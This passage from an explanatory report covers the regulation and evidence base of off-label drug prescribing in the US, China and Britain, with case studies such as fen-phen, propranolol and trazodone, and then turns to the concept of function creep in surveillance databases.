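A firm's conduct can also be evidence that it intended an off-label use. In *United States v. Facteau*, prosecutors charged two executives of Acclarent, which sold a small sinus device that the FDA had cleared for use with saline. Prosecutors presented evidence that Acclarent had designed the device to release a steroid and had trained its sales staff to sell it for that use. A jury convicted both men of misdemeanours, and an appeals court upheld the convictions in 2023.

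In 2021 the FDA amended its regulations to clarify that it won't treat a firm as intending an unapproved use solely because the firm knows that doctors prescribe its product that way. Without that limit, a company that noticed an unexpected rise in off-label prescriptions for migraine might have to stop supplying the drug or avoid looking at its sales data.

### Liability, insurance and reports of harm

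Prescribing off-label isn't malpractice by itself, but it can lead to a malpractice claim. The patient must show that the doctor fell below the standard of a reasonably careful colleague and that this caused an injury. The patient's lawyer may cite a warning on the label, and the doctor's lawyer may respond with clinical guidelines or published trials. Coverys, a malpractice insurer, quotes the FDA's position that good medical practice requires doctors to use legally available products "according to their best knowledge". The FDA also expects doctors who go beyond the label to have a sound scientific reason and keep records.

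Lawsuits come only after someone is hurt, and they depend on the patient learning what went wrong. Most people don't know that doctors may prescribe drugs for uses the FDA hasn't reviewed. The Congressional Research Service lists a duty to tell patients about such uses as an option Congress might consider.

Insurers can act earlier, because many patients can't afford expensive drugs without coverage. Insurers often rely on compendia, reference works that list approved and off-label uses of drugs and assess the evidence for them. Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, has to cover an off-label use only if at least one of three named compendia supports it, according to the National Health Law Program's *Medicaid Off-Label Drugs* (2022). Medicare, the programme for older people, pays for off-label chemotherapy if one of five compendia lists the use as medically accepted.

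The compendia thus work as a second, looser form of approval. In one study of 43 cancer drugs, the labels listed 99 uses, while a compendium that Medicare relies on accepted 451. The compendia limit the use of cheap drugs much less, because patients can pay for those themselves and insurers have less reason to check.

After approval, manufacturers must pass on to the FDA any reports they receive of serious harm, including harm from off-label uses. Doctors and patients can also report directly. The FDA may respond with a new warning on the label or, in serious cases, seek the drug's withdrawal. But 50 reports of seizures among people who took a drug off-label for depression would be more worrying if 1,000 people took it for that than if a million did. Prescriptions don't record the reason, so the FDA often doesn't know how many people took a drug for a particular use. The Congressional Research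 Service suggests that doctors could write the reason on each prescription, or that confidential registries could collect off-label uses and their results.

### Restricted distribution

For a few dangerous drugs, the FDA can impose a safety programme that limits who prescribes or dispenses them. The programme may require doctors to have special training, pharmacies to be certified, or patients to have a laboratory test before they receive each supply.

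Thalidomide returned to the market under such restrictions in 1998, when the FDA approved it for a painful complication of leprosy and required the manufacturer to run a programme of registration, contraception and pregnancy tests. Doctors soon prescribed it mostly for cancer, above all multiple myeloma, a use the FDA didn't approve until 2006. The programme still applied to those patients because the danger to a foetus is the same whatever disease the patient has, but it didn't establish whether thalidomide worked against cancer.

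### Extra exclusivity for trials in children

Children are the best-known group for whom doctors have to prescribe off-label. Companies had little reason to test drugs in children, since most drugs sell mainly to adults and doctors could prescribe them to children anyway. In 1997 Congress began rewarding companies for pediatric studies. If the FDA sends a company a written request for specific studies and the company carries them out properly, it gets six more months of protection from generic competitors.

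The offer is attractive because the extra six months also apply to the drug's adult uses. For a drug that earns $1 billion a year, they would be worth up to about $500 million in sales, even if children account for a tiny part of the total. The company gets the reward even if the studies show that the drug doesn't work in children. Otherwise it would have a reason to test only drugs that were likely to succeed, and doctors would rarely learn which ones to avoid giving to children.

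The incentive makes patients and insurers pay the higher price for longer. It's also worth nothing once generic versions are on sale, so Congress added a public programme in 2002 to study older drugs. A 2003 law then required studies in children for many new drugs and for new uses, doses and forms of existing ones, although the FDA can waive or postpone them. The incentive complements this requirement because the FDA can use it to request studies of uses that the company never planned to sell.

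### The dispute over manufacturers' speech

Drug companies accused of breaking the promotion ban have made very large payments. In 2012 GlaxoSmithKline agreed to pay $3 billion and pleaded guilty to charges that included promoting the antidepressant Paxil for patients under 18, for whom the FDA had not approved it. The payment also covered other allegations, such as failing to report safety data. According to a 2018 report cited in AARP's *Off-Label Drug Use*, penalties for unlawful promotion, off-label and otherwise, totaled more than $11 billion between 2004 and 2017.

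Many of these cases relied on the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover money from anyone who causes a false claim on public funds. If a company promotes a use that Medicaid doesn't cover, and pharmacies then bill Medicaid for it, the government can argue that the company caused the false claims. Employees who report such conduct can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money. Companies usually settle, partly because a conviction can shut them out of public insurance programmes, so courts have had few chances to decide whether treating promotion as the cause of false claims is compatible with freedom of speech.

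In *United States v. Caronia* (2012), an appeals court in New York voted two to one to throw out the conviction of Alfred Caronia, a sales representative for the maker of the narcolepsy drug Xyrem. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Loses Battle to Limit Truthful, Non-Misleading Off-Label Promotion of Approved Drugs* recounts that he was caught on tape promoting the drug to doctors for unapproved uses. The majority reasoned that truthful promotion of a lawful use is protected speech, so the statute couldn't make that speech a crime in itself.

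Manufacturers argue that a rule letting everyone but the company talk about an off-label use may leave doctors less informed. They point to the fact that a doctor may lawfully prescribe the drug for that use, and say the company often knows more about the drug than anyone else.

The FDA replies that if a company could advertise a use after one encouraging study, it would have less reason to pay for a trial that might fail. Doctors would then hear more claims with less evidence behind them. The agency also cites reviews which found that studies paid for by manufacturers tend to favour their products. A company can mislead doctors by choosing which studies to mention, even if it describes each one truthfully.

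*Caronia* gave companies a strong argument but left the government a way around it, as industry lawyers predicted in Citeline's *Off-Label Enforcement, Not Promotion, May See First Changes After Free Speech Ruling*. In *Amarin v FDA*, a 2015 case, a judge in the same circuit barred the FDA from acting against Amarin's truthful statements about its purified fish-oil drug, Vascepa. The statements concerned a use that the agency had reviewed and refused to approve. But in *Facteau*, the appeals court in Boston accepted that prosecutors may use speech as evidence of what a product is for.

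The two lines of cases are hard to reconcile in practice. Prosecutors in Boston can use a sales representative's truthful remark as evidence of a crime, though in New York the remark can't itself be the crime. Even the trial judge in *Facteau* thought the regulatory scheme "needs to be rethought".

### What the January 2025 guidance permits

The FDA has tried to let companies share some information about unapproved uses without abandoning the ban on promoting them. It issued guidance on sharing journal articles in 2009 and published revised drafts in 2014 and 2023. The final version, from January 2025, covers unsolicited scientific information about an unapproved use that a firm sends to health professionals who treat individual patients. If the firm follows the recommendations, the FDA doesn't intend to treat the communication "standing alone" as evidence of a new intended use. The agency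 could still consider it together with other evidence, such as a plan to pay sales staff for off-label prescriptions.

The firm has to start from a publication of a recognised kind, and it may add a presentation of its own.

| Material | Main conditions |
|---|---|
| Journal article | Complete and unaltered, peer-reviewed, from an independent journal that requires authors to disclose conflicts of interest |
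| Clinical guideline | Based on a rigorous review of the evidence, with each recommendation graded, and revised when important evidence appears |
| Textbook or online reference work | Written by experts and issued by an independent publisher of scientific or medical material |
| The firm's own presentation | Limited to what the source publication supports, supplied together with it, and clearly marked as the firm's work |

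The studies in these publications must be scientifically sound. The FDA regards randomised, double-blind trials as the strongest kind of study for drugs, but it also accepts well-conducted observational studies. The 2023 draft would also have required the information to be "clinically relevant". Ropes & Gray (2025), a law firm that advises medical companies, reports that the FDA dropped this requirement after objections that doctors should judge relevance for themselves. Some early-stage research can now qualify.

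A firm should check the state of knowledge every time it shares a publication. The FDA gives the example of drugs that doctors once used to suppress minor heart-rhythm problems after a heart attack. The drugs suppressed the problems, but a controlled trial found that patients who took them were two and a half times as likely to die. A firm that still handed out the older, favourable articles would lose the guidance's protection.

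The firm should also give doctors information that the article might leave out. It should state that the FDA hasn't approved the use and that its safety and effectiveness haven't been established. It should list the approved uses and relevant serious risks, supply the current label, name any authors it paid, and describe the study's limitations. It should also report any other sound studies that reached conflicting conclusions.

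Finally, the FDA wants firms to keep this information apart from advertising. It recommends separate web pages, emails and areas of a conference stand. A representative can deliver both kinds of material on one visit but shouldn't mix them. A firm's own presentation falls outside the policy if it uses gifts, jingles, celebrity endorsements or emotional images, such as "a basket of puppies". The FDA reasons that such techniques influence even highly trained doctors, whatever the quality of the evidence.

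The epilepsy drug's maker could send a neurologist the full report of a sound migraine trial, with the disclosures and a plain summary of the results, but it couldn't add an invitation to "start improving your patients' lives today".

The guidance isn't legally binding, and it didn't take effect on release. Its cover is marked "not for current implementation" because the White House budget office must first approve the paperwork it would require from firms. The FDA's web page still carried that notice in March 2026. Even full compliance would give a firm only limited protection. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Guidance Regarding the Promotion of Off-Label Uses of Drugs* noted that the 2009 version didn't bind people outside the agency who bring cases under the False Claims Act.

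### The challenge from Vanda and a new draft for insurers

In April 2025 Vanda Pharmaceuticals sued the FDA over the guidance. Vanda sells Hetlioz, which the FDA has approved for certain sleep disorders but had refused to approve for jet lag. According to Steptoe, Vanda wanted to send doctors three peer-reviewed studies about jet lag, with its own summaries. It objected to including a statement that the drug's safety and effectiveness for jet lag had not been established. Vanda believes they have been, and argued that requiring the statement would force it to express an opinion it doesn't hold.

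Steptoe expected the FDA to answer that the guidance only recommends the statement and doesn't require it. That is formally correct, but a firm that omits the statement loses the guidance's protection, so a cautious legal department may see little difference between a recommendation and a requirement.

Vanda also challenged the refusal, and in August 2025 an appeals court called the FDA's treatment of Vanda's trial evidence "cursory". The two sides then agreed to pause or drop several disputes, and the agency promised to review the jet lag application again by 7 January 2026, according to Fierce Pharma's *Vanda and the FDA make nice, agreeing to squash several disputes* (2025). The ruling exposes a weakness in the FDA's position, because a ban on promoting unapproved uses is easier to defend if the agency reviews applications for approval carefully.

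In June 2026 the FDA proposed changes to a related policy in a revised draft of *Drug and Device Manufacturer Communications With Payors, Formulary Committees, and Similar Entities* (2026). "Payors" here are mainly insurers and the committees that choose drugs for hospitals. They often have to plan their spending before the FDA decides on a new drug or a new use, so they want information early. A law passed in December 2022 protects firms that give them truthful information about uses still under investigation, if the firms meet certain conditions. The FDA would extend the same treatment to other unapproved uses.

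The FDA lets manufacturers tell insurers more than they can tell doctors because insurers employ people who can critically evaluate a statistical analysis, whereas a busy doctor often lacks the time or training to do so. RAPS's *Industry groups seek clarity, flexibility in manufacturer-payor communications guidance* reports that industry groups have asked the agency for more clarity and flexibility in the draft guidance.

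### China puts conditions on the prescription

China's Physician Law of 2021 regulates off-label prescribing, which American federal law mostly does not. Liang and Cai (2025) describe the law's four conditions in *Off-label drug use in China after the Physician Law (2021)*. There must be no effective or better treatment, sound medical evidence must support the use, the patient must give informed consent, and the hospital must have a system for reviewing such prescriptions.

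Committee review of every off-label prescription would be slow, so many hospitals keep a catalogue of off-label uses they have already assessed. A doctor prescribing a listed use may need approval only from the pharmacy and medical affairs departments. An unlisted use, which usually has weaker evidence or higher risks, also goes to the hospital's drug, quality and ethics committees.

The most direct evidence of a change comes from the obstetrics department of one hospital in Lianyungang, where researchers compared the first half of 2021 with the first half of 2022. The share of off-label use without sufficient evidence fell from 8.29 to 2.51 percent among outpatients and from 30.00 to 9.03 percent among inpatients. Liang and Cai interpret these declines as better compliance with the law.

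The fall is large, and the reviewers looked at more than 3,000 prescriptions in each year. But there was no comparison hospital, and a local campaign or a change of staff could have had the same effect. The law also took effect only in March 2022, two months into the six-month second period. The figures measure the evidence behind the prescriptions, not patient outcomes.

Elsewhere, compliance is uneven. Among 415 hospitals surveyed in China's Guizhou province, 63 percent required patients' consent to off-label use and 48 percent had a review procedure. Among larger hospitals, 75 percent required consent and 84 percent had a review procedure. At a hospital in Bengbu, also in China, 62 percent of off-label use in obstetrics and gynaecology lacked sufficient evidence.

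Liang and Cai also found 46 relevant court judgments from 2014 to 2024, and hospitals were liable in 41 of them. Only five of the disputes both arose and were decided after the law was passed, which is too few to show a trend, particularly since medical lawsuits take years. No judge considered whether a better treatment was available, and none of the hospital surveys covered it, so the first of the four conditions seems to have had little effect.

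Doctors and courts also disagree about what counts as evidence. Hospitals accept foreign labels, international guidelines and major trials, whereas the experts who advise Chinese courts usually look for support in authoritative Chinese textbooks and guidelines. A doctor could therefore follow the hospital's catalogue and still lose in court. In a case about consent, a court held a hospital partly liable because it had told a patient about the treatment and its risks but not that the use was off-label, even though textbooks supported the prescription.

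### The British dispute over bevacizumab

In the American cases, the government tried to stop companies from encouraging off-label uses, whereas in Britain two drug companies went to court to stop parts of the National Health Service (NHS) from encouraging one.

Bevacizumab, sold as Avastin, is a cancer drug that blocks the growth of blood vessels. In wet macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness in older people, abnormal vessels leak beneath the retina. Ophthalmologists began injecting small amounts of bevacizumab into patients' eyes in 2005, and it seemed to help. Its manufacturer had also developed a closely related drug, ranibizumab, sold as Lucentis, and sought approval only for ranibizumab to treat the eye disease. The Congressional Research Service notes that bevacizumab's lower price led many American ophthalmologists to use it anyway.

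In Britain, an injection of bevacizumab cost about £28, while the list prices of two licensed drugs were £551 for ranibizumab and £816 for aflibercept (Bayer's Eylea). The NHS had a strong reason to want bevacizumab licensed, but the regulator normally acts on a company's application, and applying would have helped a cheap drug replace an expensive one.

Public funders therefore paid for the trials. The American trial, CATT, enrolled about 1,200 patients and published its first results in 2011. After a year of monthly injections, patients could read 8.0 more letters on an eye chart with bevacizumab and 8.5 more with ranibizumab, which met the trial's test of equivalence. Serious health problems affected 24 percent of patients on bevacizumab and 19 percent of those on ranibizumab. However, many of the extra cases were conditions that nobody had linked to drugs of this kind, so chance may account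 for some of the difference.

The British trial, IVAN, followed 610 patients in 23 hospitals. After two years, patients on bevacizumab read an average of 1.4 fewer letters than those on ranibizumab, with a plausible range from 3.8 fewer to 1.0 more. The researchers had decided beforehand to count bevacizumab as no worse only if they could rule out a deficit of 3.5 letters, so it narrowly missed the standard. However, a patient would be unlikely to notice a difference of one or two letters, and in 2018 the body that writes NHS treatment guidelines concluded that there was no clinically important difference between the drugs.

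In 2017, twelve NHS purchasing bodies in the north of England decided to offer bevacizumab as the preferred treatment. Bayer and Novartis, which sells Lucentis outside the United States, asked the High Court to declare the policy unlawful, arguing that it undermined the licensing system by giving patients an unlicensed treatment to save money when licensed ones were available. The companies lost in 2018 and again on appeal in 2020. The judges accepted that hospitals had lawful ways to obtain the drug in ready-to-use syringes and that the NHS bodies could recommend it.

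The companies' argument has some merit, despite the difference in price. A licence requires someone to take responsibility for a product's quality in its approved use. Bevacizumab comes in vials meant for cancer patients, and dividing a vial into syringes for the eye creates a risk of contamination that the cancer licence doesn't address. If health services regularly chose cheaper unlicensed products, companies would also have less reason to pay for the trials that a licence requires. But in this case public funders had already paid for good trials, and the manufacturer had chosen not to apply for a licence. The British regulator licensed a version of bevacizumab made for the eye in 2024, after a different company, Outlook Therapeutics, applied.

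## Has medicine's approach to off-label use kept patients safe?

American law largely lets doctors decide whether the evidence justifies using a drug beyond its label. Whether that protects patients depends on how good the evidence usually is, and on what happens to patients when it's poor. To measure either, researchers have had to find data that link each drug to a diagnosis.

### How often doctors have good evidence

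*Off-label prescribing among office-based physicians* (Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford, 2006) gives an estimate that later research still quotes. It used a 2001 national survey of doctors to classify every pairing of drug and diagnosis, for 160 common drugs, as approved, off-label with strong scientific support, or off-label with little or none. About 150 million uses that year, or 21 percent of the total, were off-label. Of these, 73 percent had little or no scientific support, which is about 15 percent of all use of these drugs. Some drugs were used mostly off-label, including the epilepsy drug gabapentin, at 83 percent.

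In *Prevalence and relationship with health of off-label and contraindicated drug use*, Blankart and Lichtenberg (2025) studied 1.6 million prescriptions that 46,770 Americans reported in a household survey between 2016 and 2021. They put off-label use at 25 percent when they counted a prescription as on-label if the patient had any condition named on the label, even if the doctor prescribed the drug for something else. When they counted only the condition linked to the prescription, the figure rose to about 44 percent. The first method misses some off-label use, but the second is more affected by gaps in what people told the interviewers.

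Off-label prescribing is more common for children in hospital. *Off-label and unapproved pediatric drug utilization* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2024) pooled 45 studies and estimated that 46 percent of prescriptions were off-label. Individual studies ranged from about 10 to 87 percent, so the average is a poor guide to any particular hospital.

Clinical guidelines can also include off-label uses that rest on weak studies. Kateel, Hegde and Holla (2025), in *Mapping the therapeutic versatility of WHO essential medicines*, looked up 486 drugs from the World Health Organization's list of essential medicines in a reference database. Sixty percent had at least one recognised off-label use. Only 11 percent of those uses had top-grade evidence, but clinical guidelines included 64 percent of them. A hospital or insurer that accepts any use found in a guideline will therefore accept many that lack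 top-grade evidence.

### The Quebec study

The best-known study of harm in adults comes from Quebec, where some clinics used an electronic record in which doctors entered their reasons for starting each new drug and, if they stopped it, for stopping. American prescriptions leave this information out. Eguale, Buckeridge and colleagues (2016), in *Association of Off-label Drug Use and Adverse Drug Events*, used these records to follow 46,021 patients who received 151,305 new prescriptions between 2005 and 2009. According to MDedge's *Off-label prescriptions frequently cause adverse events* (2015), they found 3,484 adverse events, meaning cases where the doctor stopped a drug because of harm. Off-label uses made up 11.8 percent of the prescriptions, and about four in five of those uses lacked strong evidence.

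| Type of use | Adverse events per 10,000 person-months | Hazard ratio against on-label use (95 percent interval) |
|---|---|---|
| On-label | 12.5 | 1 (the baseline) |
| All off-label | 19.7 | 1.44 (1.30 to 1.60) |
| Off-label without strong evidence | 21.7 | 1.54 (1.37 to 1.72) |
| Off-label with strong evidence | 13.2 | 1.10 (0.88 to 1.38) |

A person-month is one patient taking one drug for one month. If 1,000 patients each took a drug for a year at these rates, about 15 would have an adverse event if the use was on-label, and about 24 if it was off-label.

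The hazard ratio compares the rates of adverse events in two groups, counting only patients still taking the drug. Here it also adjusts for other differences, such as the patient's sex and how many drugs they take. A ratio of 1.44 means that events occurred at a 44 percent higher rate, not that 44 percent of patients were harmed.

The interval gives the range of ratios that fit the data reasonably well, allowing for chance. For off-label use as a whole, the whole range is above 1, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference. For off-label use with strong evidence, the range includes 1, and the true rate could be anywhere from 12 percent lower than for on-label use to 38 percent higher. The range is wide because only about 3,400 prescriptions fell into this group. It is safer to say that the study detected no extra risk in this group than to conclude, as Eguale and colleagues do, that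 the risk was the same.

The bottom two rows of the table are more useful than the 44 percent that news reports led with. Almost all the extra harm was in the uses without strong evidence. If leaving the label were dangerous in itself, we would expect extra harm in both rows. A ban on all off-label prescribing would have taken the well-supported uses away from patients, with no detectable gain in safety from removing them. In these data, the label was a rough substitute for whether anybody had properly studied the use, which mattered more.

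The Quebec figures don't measure whether the drugs worked, though. A drug with no effect would look safe, even if patients took it instead of an effective treatment.

### What these comparisons can't settle

Doctors often prescribe drugs off-label after other treatments fail, and patients in that position may do badly whatever they take. Statisticians call this confounding by severity. Dreischulte, commenting on the Quebec study in The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Off-label prescribing linked with higher rates of adverse drug events*, suggests that such patients are more vulnerable to begin with, and that this may be why companies kept them out of the original trials.

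*Outcomes of off-label drug uses in hospitals* followed 226 patients in five hospitals. The typical patient had already tried three treatments, and for 72 percent the main reason for prescribing off-label was that earlier treatment hadn't worked well enough. About a quarter had adverse effects, but about two thirds improved at least partly. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how these patients would have done on another drug or on none.

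Researchers can adjust for the illnesses in a patient's records, but one person may be much sicker than another with the same diagnosis. After adjusting for 477 medical conditions, Blankart and Lichtenberg found that people whose prescriptions all matched their conditions were 3.4 percentage points less likely to report some limitation in daily life than those whose prescriptions matched none, and their health spending was about 11 percent lower. This could be because poorly chosen drugs made people less healthy or because less healthy people needed unusual drugs. Blankart and Lichtenberg say that their results are correlations and that unrecorded severity could explain some of them.

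The bias could also run the other way, so that the Quebec comparison understates the harm. Blankart and Lichtenberg note that sicker patients in Quebec were less likely to receive drugs off-label, perhaps because their doctors saw less room to experiment.

In *Serious Adverse Drug Reactions Associated with Off-Label and Unlicensed Drug Use*, Joksimovic, Spasic and colleagues (2026) found that reports of harm to Serbian children were more likely to describe a serious reaction when the drug was used off-label. Newborns had the highest odds of a serious report. But doctors choose which reactions to report, and newborns on hospital drugs tend to be very ill, so these reports are more useful for deciding what to investigate than for measuring risk.

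On-label prescribing doesn't guarantee safety either. By Blankart and Lichtenberg's measure, 54 percent of prescriptions went to patients with a condition that counts as a reason not to take the drug, and the share was higher for on-label prescriptions (56 percent) than off-label ones (49 percent). These figures are probably too high because the study matched drugs to broad disease codes. All stages of chronic kidney disease share one code, for instance, so a warning meant for severe cases could also be applied to mild ones. But there's no obvious reason this would make on-label prescriptions look worse than off-label ones.

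Randomised trials avoid confounding by severity, because chance decides who gets which drug. Ladanie, Ioannidis and colleagues collected 153 trials, with 24,592 patients, that compared an off-label drug with an approved one (*Off-label treatments were not consistently better or worse than approved drug treatments*, 2018). Across 25 pairs of treatments, the off-label drug was clearly better in five, clearly worse in one, and not clearly different in the other 19. This is good evidence that approval is an unreliable guide to which of two *tested* drugs is better. It is much weaker evidence about the majority of off-label uses, which lack scientific support, because researchers tend to run trials of the promising ones.

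### Fenfluramine with phentermine

The FDA approved two appetite suppressants, phentermine in 1959 and fenfluramine in 1973, each to be used alone for a few weeks to treat obesity. By the mid-1990s, doctors were widely prescribing the two together, often for many months, and patients called the combination "fen-phen". NEJM Clinician (1997) reports more than 18 million prescriptions for the drugs in 1996.

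Technicians who carried out heart ultrasounds at a practice in Fargo, North Dakota, were the first to suspect a problem. In July 1997, Mayo Clinic researchers reported 24 women with damaged heart valves who had taken the combination for about a year on average. The FDA then wrote to 700,000 health professionals and institutions asking for similar cases. By the end of September it had 113 cases that met its definition, according to the CDC's *Cardiac Valvulopathy Associated with Exposure to Fenfluramine or Dexfenfluramine* (1997). Twenty-seven of these patients had needed valve surgery, and three of them died after the operation. The manufacturers withdrew fenfluramine and its close relative dexfenfluramine that month. Between 1.2 million and 4.7 million Americans had taken one or the other.

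The FDA based its withdrawal request on ultrasound surveys of patients with no obvious heart symptoms. About a third had leaking valves, where the agency would have expected 5 percent or fewer, but the surveys had no comparison group. *Valvular abnormalities and cardiovascular status following exposure to dexfenfluramine or phentermine/fenfluramine* (2000) reports a later study of 1,473 people in which the specialists reading the scans didn't know who had taken the drugs. They found that 13.7 percent of fen-phen patients had aortic valve leaks, roughly three times the 4.1 percent rate in similar untreated people. The harm was real but far less common than the first surveys had suggested. The study found no increase in serious events such as heart attacks.

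Keeping to the label would probably have spared most of these patients. In August 1997, FDA's *"Fen-Phen" Update* noted that the agency had no reports of valve damage in people who took fenfluramine or phentermine alone for the approved few weeks. The evaluation covered taking one drug for a few weeks, so it provided no evidence about taking two together for a year.

Dexfenfluramine complicates the case because the FDA had reviewed longer use of the drug and still missed the danger to heart valves. The agency approved it in 1996 for longer treatment of very obese people, while noting that trials hadn't established its safety beyond a year. In the 2000 study, 8.9 percent of the people who took it had leaking aortic valves.

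### Propranolol for infants

Off-label use can also give patients an effective treatment years before the regulator approves it. Infantile hemangiomas are benign growths of blood vessels in babies. Most shrink without treatment, but some threaten a child's sight or breathing. In 2007 Christine Léauté-Labrèze, a dermatologist in Bordeaux, discovered that propranolol, an old heart drug, worked against them. *FDA Approves Hemangeol* (2014) reports that it soon became doctors' first choice for the condition. However, FDAnews' *FDA Approves Pierre Fabre's Hemangeol for Infantile Hemangioma* (2014) reports that nobody had formally studied this use in children.

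The French company Pierre Fabre began a trial of oral propranolol in 2009. *A randomized, controlled trial of oral propranolol in infantile hemangioma* (Léauté-Labrèze et al., 2015) reports that infants aged one to five months received either a placebo or one of four combinations of dose and duration. Independent readers judged photographs without knowing which treatment each infant had received. According to NEJM Clinician's summary, the growth disappeared completely or almost completely in 60 percent of infants on the best combination, compared with 4 percent on placebo. Serious side effects were rare. The FDA approved the drug for this use in March 2014.

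So babies treated between 2007 and 2014 got an effective drug early. Their doctors were right, but the size of the effect also helped them. When a treatment clears 60 percent of growths and a placebo clears 4, a dermatologist can see the difference in a handful of patients. *Patient-reported Outcomes as a Source of Evidence in Off-Label Prescribing* points out, however, that a doctor often has too few cases to tell a drug's effect from a placebo effect or natural recovery. No doctor could have seen early valve damage in a fen-phen patient who felt well.

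Hormone therapy shows that an off-label use can do harm even when a plausible theory and observational data support it. The FDA had approved the therapy for symptoms of menopause, but doctors also began prescribing it to prevent heart disease because women who took it seemed to have healthier hearts. A randomised trial then found that it increased heart disease and breast cancer, as Kadiyala, Chenoweth and Watanabe (2025) recount in *Off-label policy through the lens of trazodone usage and spending*.

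### Why a company may leave a popular use untested

Propranolol was a cheap generic drug, but Pierre Fabre had developed a liquid version for infants (BioCentury's *Hemangeol regulatory update*, 2014). Approval gave the company a new product to sell, so it had a reason to pay for its trial. Many off-label uses have no sponsor with a similar incentive.

Suppose a drug could earn $100 million from a new use, and a trial costs $19 million and has an even chance of success. If nobody yet prescribes the drug for that use, the trial brings in $50 million on average, so it's worth running. Now suppose doctors already prescribe $80 million worth of it off-label. Success would add only $20 million, while failure could wipe out the $80 million. On average the company would lose $30 million in sales and still have to pay for the trial.

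The more popular an untested use becomes, the less its maker gains by testing it. Off-label use can spread quickly. Kadiyala and colleagues cite research in which it reached up to 43 percent of prescriptions within six months of a drug's approval. The right to advertise an approved use gives the maker a reason to test, but that right is worth much less for a generic drug because competitors selling the same pill would share the extra sales.

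The FDA approved trazodone for depression in 1981, for example, but doctors now mostly prescribe it for insomnia. Kadiyala and colleagues used the same household survey as Blankart and Lichtenberg, but they could rely on the diagnosis attached to each prescription. They estimate that Americans filled about 24 million trazodone prescriptions in 2019, about 85 percent of them off-label. Trazodone was the most common drug for insomnia, ahead of zolpidem, which the FDA has approved for that purpose. One attraction is that trazodone, unlike the approved sleep drugs, isn't a controlled substance.

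Experts still disagree about whether trazodone works for insomnia, despite its extensive use. The American Academy of Sleep Medicine advises doctors against it, and geriatricians worry about falls and confusion in older patients. But two reviews of the research concluded that it helps. Kadiyala and colleagues attribute the disagreement to underfunded studies that are too small to resolve it.

Patients and insurers spent about $195 million on trazodone for sleep problems in 2019, roughly ten times the $19 million that a trial for FDA approval typically costs. Insurers paid pharmacies about the same for a prescription whether it was on-label or not, so sellers lost no money when evidence was missing. Kadiyala and colleagues suggest that society should expect to have evidence for an off-label use by the time spending on it exceeds the cost of a credible trial. They propose that public agencies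 or insurers pay for such trials, as public funders did for bevacizumab.

A trial's cost isn't the only consideration, since a drug's price isn't a reliable guide to how dangerous it is. But the test relies on something insurers can measure, and it doesn't depend on the manufacturer wanting to know the answer.

### Patients who can't wait for approval

The best argument for off-label prescribing is that some patients, including many children and pregnant women, have no approved alternative. A doctor who refuses to prescribe off-label also lacks good evidence for that choice, because nobody has shown that these patients do better untreated.

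In the Netherlands, the Drug Rediscovery Protocol offers off-label treatment to people with advanced cancer who have run out of standard options, and records what happens to them. Verkerk, Spiekman and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of genomics-guided off-label treatment*, report on 1,610 of these patients. Doctors matched each patient's tumour to one of 37 drugs approved for other cancers with similar genetic changes. Among the 1,363 patients whose response the researchers could assess, about 35 percent benefited, meaning their tumour shrank or stayed stable for at least 16 weeks. Treatment caused serious side effects in 28 percent, and half the patients died within about eight months.

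Those results are modest, and the trial had no untreated group, so some tumours may have stayed stable for 16 weeks regardless of the drug. Outcomes also varied widely between patients. The ASCO Post's *DRUP Trial Investigates Use of Off-Label Drugs for Patients* reports that 67 patients either had a complete response or went at least two years without their cancer progressing.

Verkerk and colleagues recommend using these cancer drugs off-label only within programmes that systematically record benefits and harms. They run such a programme, so they could be expected to favour this approach, and a hospital without the staff to collect the data might have to turn patients away. But when a doctor prescribes off-label in the ordinary way, the next doctor learns nothing from the result. In the Dutch trial, patients whose tumours had a feature called microsatellite instability did well enough that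 the national health system agreed to pay for the treatment.

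## How does function creep happen?

Doctors and regulators judge an off-label use mainly by whether it works and whether it harms the patient. A database can meet both standards in a new use and still cause a dispute. According to *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record*, American prescription-monitoring databases began as tools for prescribers. Pharmacy boards were then linked nationally, state laws later gave the police access, and in many places investigators now use the databases to look for crimes. The records haven't changed, but a patient who fills a prescription for strong painkillers is now also supplying information to the police, and may well not know it.

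Scholars of surveillance call this kind of change function creep. They disagree about what drives it, and some doubt that the term is very useful.

### Koops's definition

Koops (2021) noted in *The concept of function creep* that hundreds of publications a year used the term to criticise new technology, yet nobody had written a paper about the concept itself. Koops defines function creep as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable" change in the "proper activity" of a data-processing system.

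As a small example, Kornweitz mentions in *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, an essay for the AI Now Institute, that employers could also track attendance with systems that control workers' access to company grounds.

The system's proper activity is what it is supposed to do, which is narrower than what it can do. A course note on digital ethics, *function creep*, gives the example of a hammer, which can crush a skull but is meant for hitting nails. The gate is meant to let the right people in. Replacing a faulty card reader helps it do this better, but using it to check attendance adds a new purpose. The course note also raises the question of who decides what is proper, and here the managers, the staff and the software's maker might disagree.

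A change is transformative if it makes the system a different kind of thing, as when a device for opening doors becomes a device for judging employees. Such a change can happen "imperceptibly" even if none of the individual steps is secret. Every worker may have received the email saying that the company would keep gate records for longer, and still not noticed that the records had become a file on their punctuality.

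Koops writes "therewith" because "contestable" follows from the rest of the definition. Nobody debated the change because nobody recognised it as a change of kind, so the people affected can fairly demand that debate now. They might still accept the new use, since a contestable change isn't necessarily wrong.

Koops also separates creep from innovation this way. Creep causes concern partly because of the new function and partly because people haven't sufficiently acknowledged it as new, according to *TILT seminar*, Tilburg University's announcement of a talk by Koops. The same attendance checks could therefore be creep at one company and innovation at another. The change is imperceptible if somebody in the personnel office simply starts running a monthly report, but not if managers present the checks to staff as a new form of supervision and argue for them, even if the plan is a bad one.

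The definition is partly about how people made a change, so we can't tell from it alone which new uses do harm. Creep can also be innocent under this definition. Koops observes that the word "creep" suggests slowness, invisibility, stealth and uncanniness. These don't always go together. The person who ran the first attendance report, for example, may have only wanted to settle one argument about overtime.

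### Why each step looks small

Koops argues that function creep is a non-linear change that looks linear, like more of the same. Once the police use the toll cameras described earlier to search for a murder suspect, using them to search for stolen cars seems a small addition. People compare each proposal with the current arrangement, and rarely with the original one.

Swedish surveillance law is an example of function creep. Markus Naarttijärvi traces how Sweden came to allow preventive surveillance, or watching people before there is a crime to investigate, in *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (Verfassungsblog, 2022).

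| Year of the law | What it allowed | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
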